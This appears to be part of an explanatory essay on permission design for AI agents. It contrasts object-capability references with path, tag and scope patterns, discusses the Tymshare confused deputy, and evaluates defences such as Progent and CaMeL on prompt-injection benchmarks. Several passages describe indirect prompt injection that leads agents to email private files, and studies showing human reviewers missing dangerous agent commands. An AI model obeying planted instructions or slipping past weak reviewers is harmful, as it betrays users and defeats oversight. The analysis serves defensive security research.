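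A reference can serve as a permission only if programs can't make one up. The operating system can ensure this by keeping a table that the program can use but not edit. In the clerk's case, entry 1 leads to pots.txt, entry 2 to tides.txt and entry 3 to fees.txt. When the agent asks to edit "file 2", the system looks up that entry. If the agent asks for "file 4", the request fails because there is no such entry. This suits agents built on language models, because a model can write any number or path, but writing it doesn't give the agent access to anything.

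According to Miller, a program can come to hold a reference in only four ways:

- It holds the reference from the start.
- It creates the object.
- Whoever creates the program gives it the reference.
- Another program that already has references to both of them passes the reference on.

So to have a spelling checker check fees.txt, the agent needs a reference to the checker as well as one to the file. Two groups of objects with no references between them can never become connected, because no object can pass a reference from one group to the other. The clerk can therefore be certain that the agent will never touch the payroll, without having to predict what it will do, as long as no chain of references connects the two.

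To let the checker read fees.txt but not change it, the agent can create a small program, a forwarder, that holds the reference to the file and passes on read requests but not write requests. The agent then gives the checker a reference to the forwarder instead of one to the file.

Revocation works in much the same way, by a method Redell described in 1974. Before the task starts, the clerk's computer puts a forwarder with an on-off switch in front of each file, gives the agent references to the forwarders, and keeps the switches. When the clerk turns them off, the agent still has its three references, but they no longer lead to the files. The checker loses access too, because its requests went through the same forwarder. This works only if nothing behind the forwarder hands out a direct reference to the file. Forwarders also make auditing harder, because an auditor who lists only the programs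 with direct references to fees.txt will find the forwarder and miss the checker.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) wrote *Capability Myths Demolished* in reply to researchers who claimed that capabilities could not be revoked or contained. Boebert (1984), for example, described a program without clearance for secrets that writes a capability into memory that a cleared program can also read. The cleared program picks it up and can then use it to write secrets where the uncleared program can read them. Miller and colleagues accepted this argument for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits that can travel as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so programs that can exchange text can't necessarily exchange capabilities.

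That reply is less reassuring for AI agents. Developers often give an agent access through a secret token, and if the token appears in the text the model reads, it can end up anywhere the model's output is sent. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from an industry group, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that such agents can keep secrets at all. They mention a proposal for an ordinary program that holds the secrets and uses them at the agent's request. The table of three files serves the same purpose, because the model handles only the numbers.

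### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The company kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

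The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open the file for output because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered several repairs:

- The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there.
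- It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were entitled to write there.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived.
- It could state for each request whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Tymshare added this option, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

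The rule for when a program could open a file grew until it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The license was a pattern permission. The compiler needed to write to one file in SYSX but could write to all of them. Even a closed list with a single entry can allow this kind of accident. If the staff had let the compiler write only to STAT, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have given (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Hardy points out that any solution has to protect that file as well.

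The accident happened because the user supplied the name of the file and the staff supplied the authority to write to it. The compiler, acting as a deputy for both, had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. It sent only a name to the operating system, which accepted any authority the compiler held that permitted the write. Miller and colleagues call authority ambient if a program exercises it without selecting it.

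With capabilities, the staff would give the compiler a reference to STAT, and the user would supply a reference to the debugging file instead of its name. A user without a reference to BILL could not supply one. Unix operating systems can already do something similar. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes how the program that starts the compiler opens the debugging file itself, under its own limited authority, and then passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file.

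Making programs select their authority isn't enough by itself to prevent confused deputy attacks. Miller and colleagues compare a program that selects carelessly to someone who tries every key on a ring until the door opens. That person has to use a key but can still open the wrong door for a stranger. Protection is stronger when no one can name a resource without also supplying the authority to use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different, and formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

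The number of files a permission covers is therefore independent of how the program holds it. The table shows the four combinations for the compiler's statistics.

| | Ambient authority | Held reference |
|---|---|---|
| One file | Permission to write to STAT: a user can misdirect output to STAT | Reference to STAT: a user who supplies only a name gets nothing |
| Whatever is in the directory | Home files license: a user can misdirect output to any file in SYSX | Reference to SYSX: covers later files, and the compiler must still specify which one it means |

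An AI agent that reads email is also a deputy, since it handles text from strangers while acting with its user's authority. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, describes how the authority accumulates. An agent connected to a file store, a database, an email account and a command line can use all four for any task, and nothing restricts a request that came from an email to the email tools.

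Held references limit the damage but don't remove the confusion. The Tymshare user could not have supplied a reference to BILL, but a model that holds references to fees.txt and to the clerk's outbox can already email the fees to a stranger. If planted text leads it to do so, it uses both references as they permit. It can't send salaries.txt, because it has no reference to that file.

### Paths, commands, tags and scopes

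Permissions for coding agents and cloud services are often written as patterns, which cover even things created after the user grants them.

| Form | Example | What it comes to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Path pattern | Edit `notes/*.txt` | Any text file that somebody saves in the folder |
| Command prefix | Run any command that begins with "make test" | Every command with that beginning, whatever follows it |
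| Tag | Restart any server tagged "test" | Any server that later receives the tag |
| OAuth scope | Read the user's email | Messages that arrive after the grant |

As with Kubernetes' label selectors, anyone who can change a tag can change what a tag rule covers. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another. Semgrep objects that it determines whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation should reach a particular resource. Published security advisories also record cases where a permitted pattern matched actions that nobody meant to allow.

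*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that makes patterns much narrower. The system checks every tool call against a policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For each argument, a rule can require an exact value, accept any value, or test the value against a pattern. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, so "tidy these three files" might produce a rule that allows edits only to those three paths. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy.

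Because planted text might influence those proposals, an ordinary program compares each new policy with the old one. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The program, called an SMT solver, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If one exists, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, the change takes effect automatically. Replacing permission for `notes/*.txt` with permission for `notes/fees.txt` narrows the policy. Replacing `notes/fees.txt` with `notes/tides.txt` is an expansion, even though each policy allows edits to only one file.

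On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, the results depended on how Progent handled the changes.

| Setting | Attacks that succeed on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

So most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything untrusted. The last figure assumes an unusually good reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments and rejects every malicious address. When every expansion was approved, the success rate of attacks on a second benchmark, ASB, fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules based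 on names are bound to have trouble telling these apart, and Shi and colleagues think people would too, unless they already knew which tools to trust.

In both tests the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. The overhead includes at least one extra call to a language model after each tool call, to decide whether the policy needs changing. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Progent also helped with Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, but there were fewer successful attacks to prevent. Only 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5 per cent succeeded with Progent.

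An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), points out that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. It also warns that planted text may lead the system to loosen its own rules. The solver reveals any loosening, but someone still has to reject it.

Progent's rules compare strings, so they are not capabilities. A rule that allows edits to notes/fees.txt works like a list entry with the path as its identifier. If someone puts another file at that path, even between the check and the edit, the rule covers the new file.

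### What CaMeL calls a capability

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects agents by separating the plan from the material it works on. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but none of the files or messages, and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text.
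3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each value came from, and checks any security policies before each tool call.

For the clerk's request, the program would read each file, have the quarantined model tidy the text, and save the result. If fees.txt contained a planted instruction to email the contents to a stranger, the email would not go out, because the program has no step that sends email. Untrusted text can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. It could still lead the quarantined model to produce nonsense, which the program would save to fees.txt.

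CaMeL attaches what it calls capabilities to values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which formalises them, represents each one as a pair:

$$(\text{sources that influenced the value},\ \text{components that may read it})$$

A CaMeL capability is a label on a piece of data, not a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense or in Miller's. An object capability is a reference that lets its holder use something. Holding labelled data doesn't authorise anyone to do anything with it, and the label is only something for a policy to check. If the text of fees.txt carries a label that permits only the clerk to read it, a policy can block an email of that text to anyone else.

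A reference to fees.txt determines who can open the file, but it has no effect on where the text goes once a program has read it. A label stays with the text and carries over to any summary made from it, but it doesn't give a program access to any files. An agent that handles private material could use both.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But Shi and colleagues note that it requires changes inside the agent and affects the agent's performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the performance loss comparatively modest.

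They also found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect a system in which agents give each other tasks. Text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as part of its instructions. This is close to Hardy's problem, since the receiving agent can't tell which part of the message comes from someone entitled to give it orders. Their extension sends instructions and data through separate channels. They tested it with five language models on MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and on an industrial benchmark. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with the extension. The extension reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

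The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 per cent may matter more than its size suggests, because it depends on which attacks the benchmark contains, and an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures measure the benefit of a fixed plan and not of the labels that CaMeL calls capabilities.

### Work on files that don't exist yet

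Tidying three known files is an easy case for references. If the clerk instead asks an agent to find out why the tide calculator gives wrong times and fix it, neither of them knows in advance which files the agent will need. The argument for patterns runs as follows:

1. Open-ended work requires files that nobody can list at the start.
2. With a strict list, the agent has to ask for each additional file.
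3. A user who gets many such requests stops reading them and eventually grants broad access to make them stop.
4. So a strict list ends up giving the agent more access than a sensible pattern would have.

Bucci and colleagues support the first three steps. They say that one can't know in advance what permissions an agent will need, and that asking every time causes "May I?" fatigue. In their account of authority creep, a cautious user starts with few permissions, approves nearly every request, begins to click without thinking, and finally grants a great deal at once. They argue from experience and don't offer measurements, but the account is plausible. An agent that needs a new file every two minutes would ask 240 questions in an eight-hour day, and answering them at 15 seconds each would take the user an hour.

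Progent's results suggest that step 2 can be less of a burden. Only 6 per cent of its policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a job with 50 changes would lead to about three questions. But Shi and colleagues had already allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools for those tests, and an agent that had to ask before reading each file would ask far more often.

Step 1 also covers two kinds of file. The agent creates some of them, and under Miller's rules a program that creates an object automatically holds a reference to it. The clerk could give the agent a narrowed folder reference that lets it create files but not open existing ones. The agent could then split fees.txt into two files and edit both, but it could not open a colleague's salaries.txt.

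For files that other people create, she could give the agent a reference to the whole folder. This is a real capability that nobody can forge and she can revoke, and unlike a path pattern, it stays with the same folder if somebody renames it. But like a standing description, it covers whatever is in the folder at the time. When the colleague saves salaries.txt there, the agent can open it, just as it could with `notes/*.txt`. Anyone who can save files in the folder therefore decides what the agent can reach there. To keep new files out, the clerk's computer would have to open each file now in the folder and pass the agent a reference to it. The agent would then have to ask for any file that arrived later.

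Semgrep proposes making such requests routine. Under its plan for A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together, an agent requests access by stating a purpose, a set of resources, a list of operations and an expiry time. The server grants only what the request, its own offer and the applicable policy all permit. Every later call must cite the grant, and an agent that passes work to another can give that agent a narrower grant.

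In the proposal's example, however, the grant covers everything under a folder of quarterly reports, so it still contains a path pattern. The expiry time limits how many new files the grant can cover. If people add $\lambda$ files an hour to the folder, a grant that lasts $h$ hours covers $\lambda h$ new files on average. At three files an hour, that is 24 files for an eight-hour grant and a quarter of a file for a five-minute one. Shorter grants also mean more requests, which brings back the fatigue unless software answers them.

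Each call in the example also cites the grant in one field and gives the file's path in another, which again separates the name from the authority. Bucci and colleagues warn that any permission covering many resources creates this opening for a confused deputy. Their remedy is for the holder to narrow the permission to the one resource it means to use and send the narrowed permission with the request. The A2A proposal allows this, and one of its examples narrows a grant from the reports folder to a single summary. Narrowing would protect the Tymshare billing records if the user did it, because a user with no authority over BILL would have no permission to narrow. It would not help if an agent held permission for the whole folder and chose the wrong file because of something it had read.

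A person or a rule also has to answer the agent's requests. Bucci and colleagues suggest asking the user only about risky or previously specified cases and leaving the rest to conservative rules. If a rule approves every request for a text file in the notes folder, the agent will ask for salaries.txt and get it. Each grant names a single file, but the rule decides which files the agent can have, just as a rule decided what went on the removal list that the harbour office's software rebuilt every night.

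## Combining a list with a description

The harbour office doesn't have to choose between its two orders. It can also give the robot a list and a description together. As before, $F(x,t)$ means that $x$ fits the description at time $t$, and $D_t$ is the set of objects that exist then. Let $L$ be the list of targets and $E$ a list of pots to leave alone. $M(x,0)$ means that software accepted $x$ at time zero, and $R(x)$ that a reviewer then approved it. The main combinations are

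$$T_t = \{x \in L : F(x,t)\} \quad \text{(rechecked list)}$$

$$T_t = \{x \in D_t : F(x,t) \land x \notin E\} \quad \text{(description with exclusions)}$$

$$T_t = \{x \in D_0 : M(x,0) \land R(x)\} \quad \text{(reviewed list)}$$

| Combination | Errors it removes | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecked list, compared with a plain list | Lifting pot 9 after its owner has baited it again | Leaving a listed pot that the robot wrongly judges to be in use |
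| Description with exclusions, compared with a plain description | Lifting a weedy pot that the office knows is in use | Leaving an excluded pot after its owner has given it up |
| Reviewed list, compared with a standing description | Wrong proposals that the reviewer catches | Right proposals that the reviewer rejects; newcomers and stale entries after the freeze |

Rechecking a target helps only if a failed check stops the action. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that officers ignored alerts in the Pentagon's own targeting platform before the Minab strike. Commanders who ignored the alerts were left with only a plain list. Analysts had reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order makes sense for catching targets that have moved, but a building's use can change while it stays in place.

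If a tag is too dirty to read, the robot can't match the pot to a list, so it will leave a pot on a target list alone but may lift one on an exclusion list. The office can prevent this by forbidding the robot to lift any pot whose tag it can't read, although the robot will then leave some abandoned pots behind. Exclusions can also be descriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies" for a coding agent, which are kinds of action that its software check is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside site. Such a rule also covers secrets created after the rule was written.

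### Two tests on every pot

A robot with a rechecked list has to match a pot's tag to the list and judge that the pot is abandoned. Suppose it recognises 98 per cent of abandoned pots and wrongly accepts 3 per cent of pots in use. Its tag test matches 90 per cent of listed pots and wrongly passes 0.1 per cent of the others. If the errors are independent, the robot accepts $0.98 \times 0.90$, or about 88 per cent, of listed, abandoned pots. It wrongly accepts $0.03 \times 0.001$, or 0.003 per cent, of unlisted pots in use.

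| Pot | Plain list | Standing description | Rechecked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed and still abandoned | 90% | 98% | 88.2% |
| Listed but back in use | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |
| Abandoned since the survey | 0.1% | 98% | 0.098% |
| Unlisted and in use | 0.1% | 3% | 0.003% |

The table gives the chance that the robot lifts each kind of pot. The very low figure in the last row doesn't apply to stale entries. Pot 9 does carry tag 9, so the tag test won't rule it out, and only the recognition test can stop the robot from lifting it. One stale entry adds more than twenty times as many expected wrong lifts as forty unlisted working pots combined.

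The errors also may not be independent. Veterinary researchers face the same problem when an animal counts as infected only if it tests positive twice. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, corrects each product with a covariance, a measure of how far two results vary together. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the rates at which the tests accept true targets, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the rates at which they accept others, the chances of passing both are

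$$s_1 s_2 + c_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_1 f_2 + c_f.$$

When the tests tend to agree, both covariances are positive, but the limits in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* imply that each joint rate cannot exceed the lower of the two single rates. The robot's true acceptance rate therefore lies between 88.2 and 90 per cent, and its false acceptance rate between 0.003 and 0.1 per cent. The lower figure in each range assumes independence, so that assumption can understate the false acceptance rate by a factor of up to 33.

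*Prevalence of respiratory disease in Irish preweaned dairy calves* attributes such dependence to a hidden factor that affects both tests. In the bay, this could be mud, which hides weed and bait and also smears the tags. Suppose a tenth of the pots lie in muddy water, and the tests are independent within muddy water and within clear water.

| | Clear water | Muddy water | Whole bay |
|---|---|---|---|
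| Recognises an abandoned pot | 99.5% | 84.5% | 98% |
| Matches a listed tag | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| Both, for a true target | 97.5% | 15.2% | 89.3% |
| Wrongly accepts a pot in use | 1% | 21% | 3% |
| Wrongly matches an unlisted tag | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| Both, for an unlisted pot in use | 0.0001% | 0.19% | 0.019% |

Each test has the same overall error rates as before, but the robot now lifts unlisted working pots six times as often as the simple product predicts. It also lifts slightly more of its true targets, because the two tests tend to fail on the same pots. If a storm muddies half the bay, the robot finds only 56 per cent of its targets, and its false rate rises to nearly 0.1 per cent.

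A third test that also needs a clear view would do little about this. Forbidding lifts in muddy water would help much more, because under the original conditions it would prevent more than 99 per cent of the wrong lifts of unlisted pots while reducing the share of true targets lifted by only 1.5 percentage points.

A target list and a no-strike list can also be wrong together if they draw on the same database, so comparing them may not reveal the error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Pentagon doctrine names a single database, which dates from the 1980s, as the national source for both. If that database records a school as a naval facility, the error can put the building on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

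### When the cheapest order changes

Whether a rechecked list is worth its missed pots depends on the bay. Suppose the robot makes one sweep some time after the diver's survey. Since then, $n$ more pots have become abandoned and $s$ of the twelve listed pots have gone back into use. The bay also holds forty other working pots. Leaving an abandoned pot costs 1, and lifting a pot in use costs $c$. With the rates above and independent errors, the expected costs are

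$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{list}} &= 0.1(12-s) + 0.999n + c(0.9s + 0.04)\\
C_{\text{description}} &= 0.02(12-s+n) + 0.03c(s+40)\\
C_{\text{rechecked}} &= 0.118(12-s) + 0.999n + c(0.027s + 0.0012).
\end{aligned}$$

The table starts from one case and changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | Plain list | Standing description | Rechecked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new pots, one stale entry, $c = 5$ | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
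| Ten new pots | 15.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| No stale entries | 3.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Six stale entries | 29.8 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| $c = 1$ | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| $c = 20$ | 21.9 | 24.9 | 3.9 |

A plain list does better only when almost no entries are stale, and then only slightly. With no stale entries, the recheck is worthwhile if a wrong lift is more than 5.6 times as bad as a missed pot. One stale entry lowers that threshold to 0.2. With two or more, the standing description also beats the plain list for any value of $c$, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

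The closer contest is between the description and the rechecked list. The rechecked list is cheaper when

$$c > \frac{0.098(12-s) + 0.979n}{1.2 + 0.003s}.$$

The top line is the number of extra pots it misses, and the bottom line is the number of wrong lifts it avoids. With one stale entry, the break-even value of $c$ is 2.5 for two new pots and 9 for ten, so each new pot raises that value by about 0.8.

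These numbers grow as the list ages. If fishers abandon two pots a day and each pot's owner returns after ten days on average, the break-even value rises from about 2.5 one day after the survey to about 8.5 after a week. An office that considers a wrong lift five times as bad as a missed pot should use the rechecked list for the first three days and then either switch to the description or send the diver down again. A new survey may be slow. According to the Los Angeles Times, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017 and needed more than a year to update the critical information.

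Unfamiliar objects can reverse the result. If the bay also holds the fifty unfamiliar objects from the earlier example, the description order leads to ten more wrong lifts. The break-even value for two new pots and one stale entry then falls from 2.5 to about 0.3. An office needs to know how its robot handles unfamiliar objects, as well as how fast the bay changes, before choosing a standing description.

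### A description that fits only one thing

The office could narrow the description instead of adding a list. If it specified an abandoned blue pot with a torn side, under the pier, only one pot would fit, and the description could be seen as a list with one entry.

A description with enough conditions can send the robot to the same pot today as a list entry would, but each added condition is another thing that can stop being true of the target. Suppose there are a million objects, and each condition holds for one in ten of them, independently of the others. With six conditions, about one other object will also fit the description. With nine, the expected number falls to 0.001, so a duplicate is very unlikely. But if each condition independently has a 98 per cent chance of still holding for the target a year later, there is only an 83 per cent chance that all nine will. If one condition is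 that the pot has a torn side, the description stops fitting when somebody mends it, while a list entry still works provided the identifier survives.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, used a very narrow description of its target. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a report for the security company Symantec, that the worm was meant to sabotage a specific industrial control system, probably in Iran and possibly at a gas pipeline or power plant, by reprogramming its controllers. Researchers now generally believe the target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

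Stuxnet in effect had a broad description of where to copy itself and a narrow one of where to do damage, so it spread much more widely than it acted. By the end of September 2010 it had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to the Symantec figures in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections back to five organisations. If the narrow description had wrongly matched one computer in 10,000, it would have set off the sabotage about ten times among 100,000 computers. Such errors are easier to avoid with a digital configuration, which a program can compare exactly, than with weed on a pot.

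The narrow condition was still a description rather than a list entry. A second plant with the same configuration would also have met it, and the intended plant would have stopped meeting it if its configuration had changed. Stuxnet was also set to stop infecting computers after 24 June 2012, which limited how long it could keep reaching new machines that might meet the condition. The spread still caused harm despite the narrow payload, because the owners of the other infected computers had to remove the worm.

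### How well people check a machine's proposals

The accuracy of a reviewed list depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. In the earlier example of the robot that met unfamiliar objects, about 28 objects passed as abandoned pots, and 16 of them were not. A reviewer who caught 82 per cent of those mistakes would leave three on the list, and one who caught 31 per cent would leave eleven.

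In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of wrong digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. A wrong tag number resembles a wrong digit, whereas a working pot that the software classifies as abandoned is an error about what counts. Reviewers are therefore likely to be better at confirming a pot's identity than at noticing that the pot shouldn't be on the list.

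A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People made fewer corrections when they also had to supply the right figure, but they were no less accurate, because they also changed fewer correct entries. An office that wants its officer to reject doubtful pots should still make rejecting as easy as approving.

Software also tends to send reviewers the hardest cases, because it proposes whatever most resembles a target. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed students a passport photograph with the eight most similar faces from a large database, and asked whether the same person was among them. For adult faces, the students were right 45 per cent of the time. The person was present in half of the trials, so someone who always answered "not present" would have scored 50 per cent. Passport officers who used the system at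 work did no better than untrained people, but seven specialist examiners scored 20 percentage points higher.

Reviewers can also give up a correct judgement because a machine disagrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting evidence against them, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The estimates do vary a great deal:

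- Dratsch and colleagues, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.
- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. They dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake in 29. The rate must be higher among the assessments where the AI was actually wrong.
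- Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or an analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public.

The pathologists and the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice. This may have helped them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The office could easily have its officer judge each photograph before the software's label appears. Expertise probably helps too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks like their real work. Three of the nine also had experts do such tasks, and those three found much weaker effects.

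People get worse at reviewing commands as they review more of them. In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands one at a time, and the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people protecting real work might do better. Anthropic also sells the software check that it compared with the testers.

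The software check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that it let through. If their errors had been independent of the software's, they would have blocked about 16. Whatever made a command look harmless to the software seems to have made it look harmless to the testers too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89 per cent to just under 90.

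Anthropic's users reject 3 per cent of single requests but 39 per cent of whole plans. This suggests that an officer might give more attention to one list of 28 pots than to 28 separate questions. The evidence is weak, since users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

A reviewer who notices an error also has to be able to change the list. The Los Angeles Times reported that staff reviewed the building at Minab several more times in the years after the analyst's 2019 note, but that none of them updated the targeting database.
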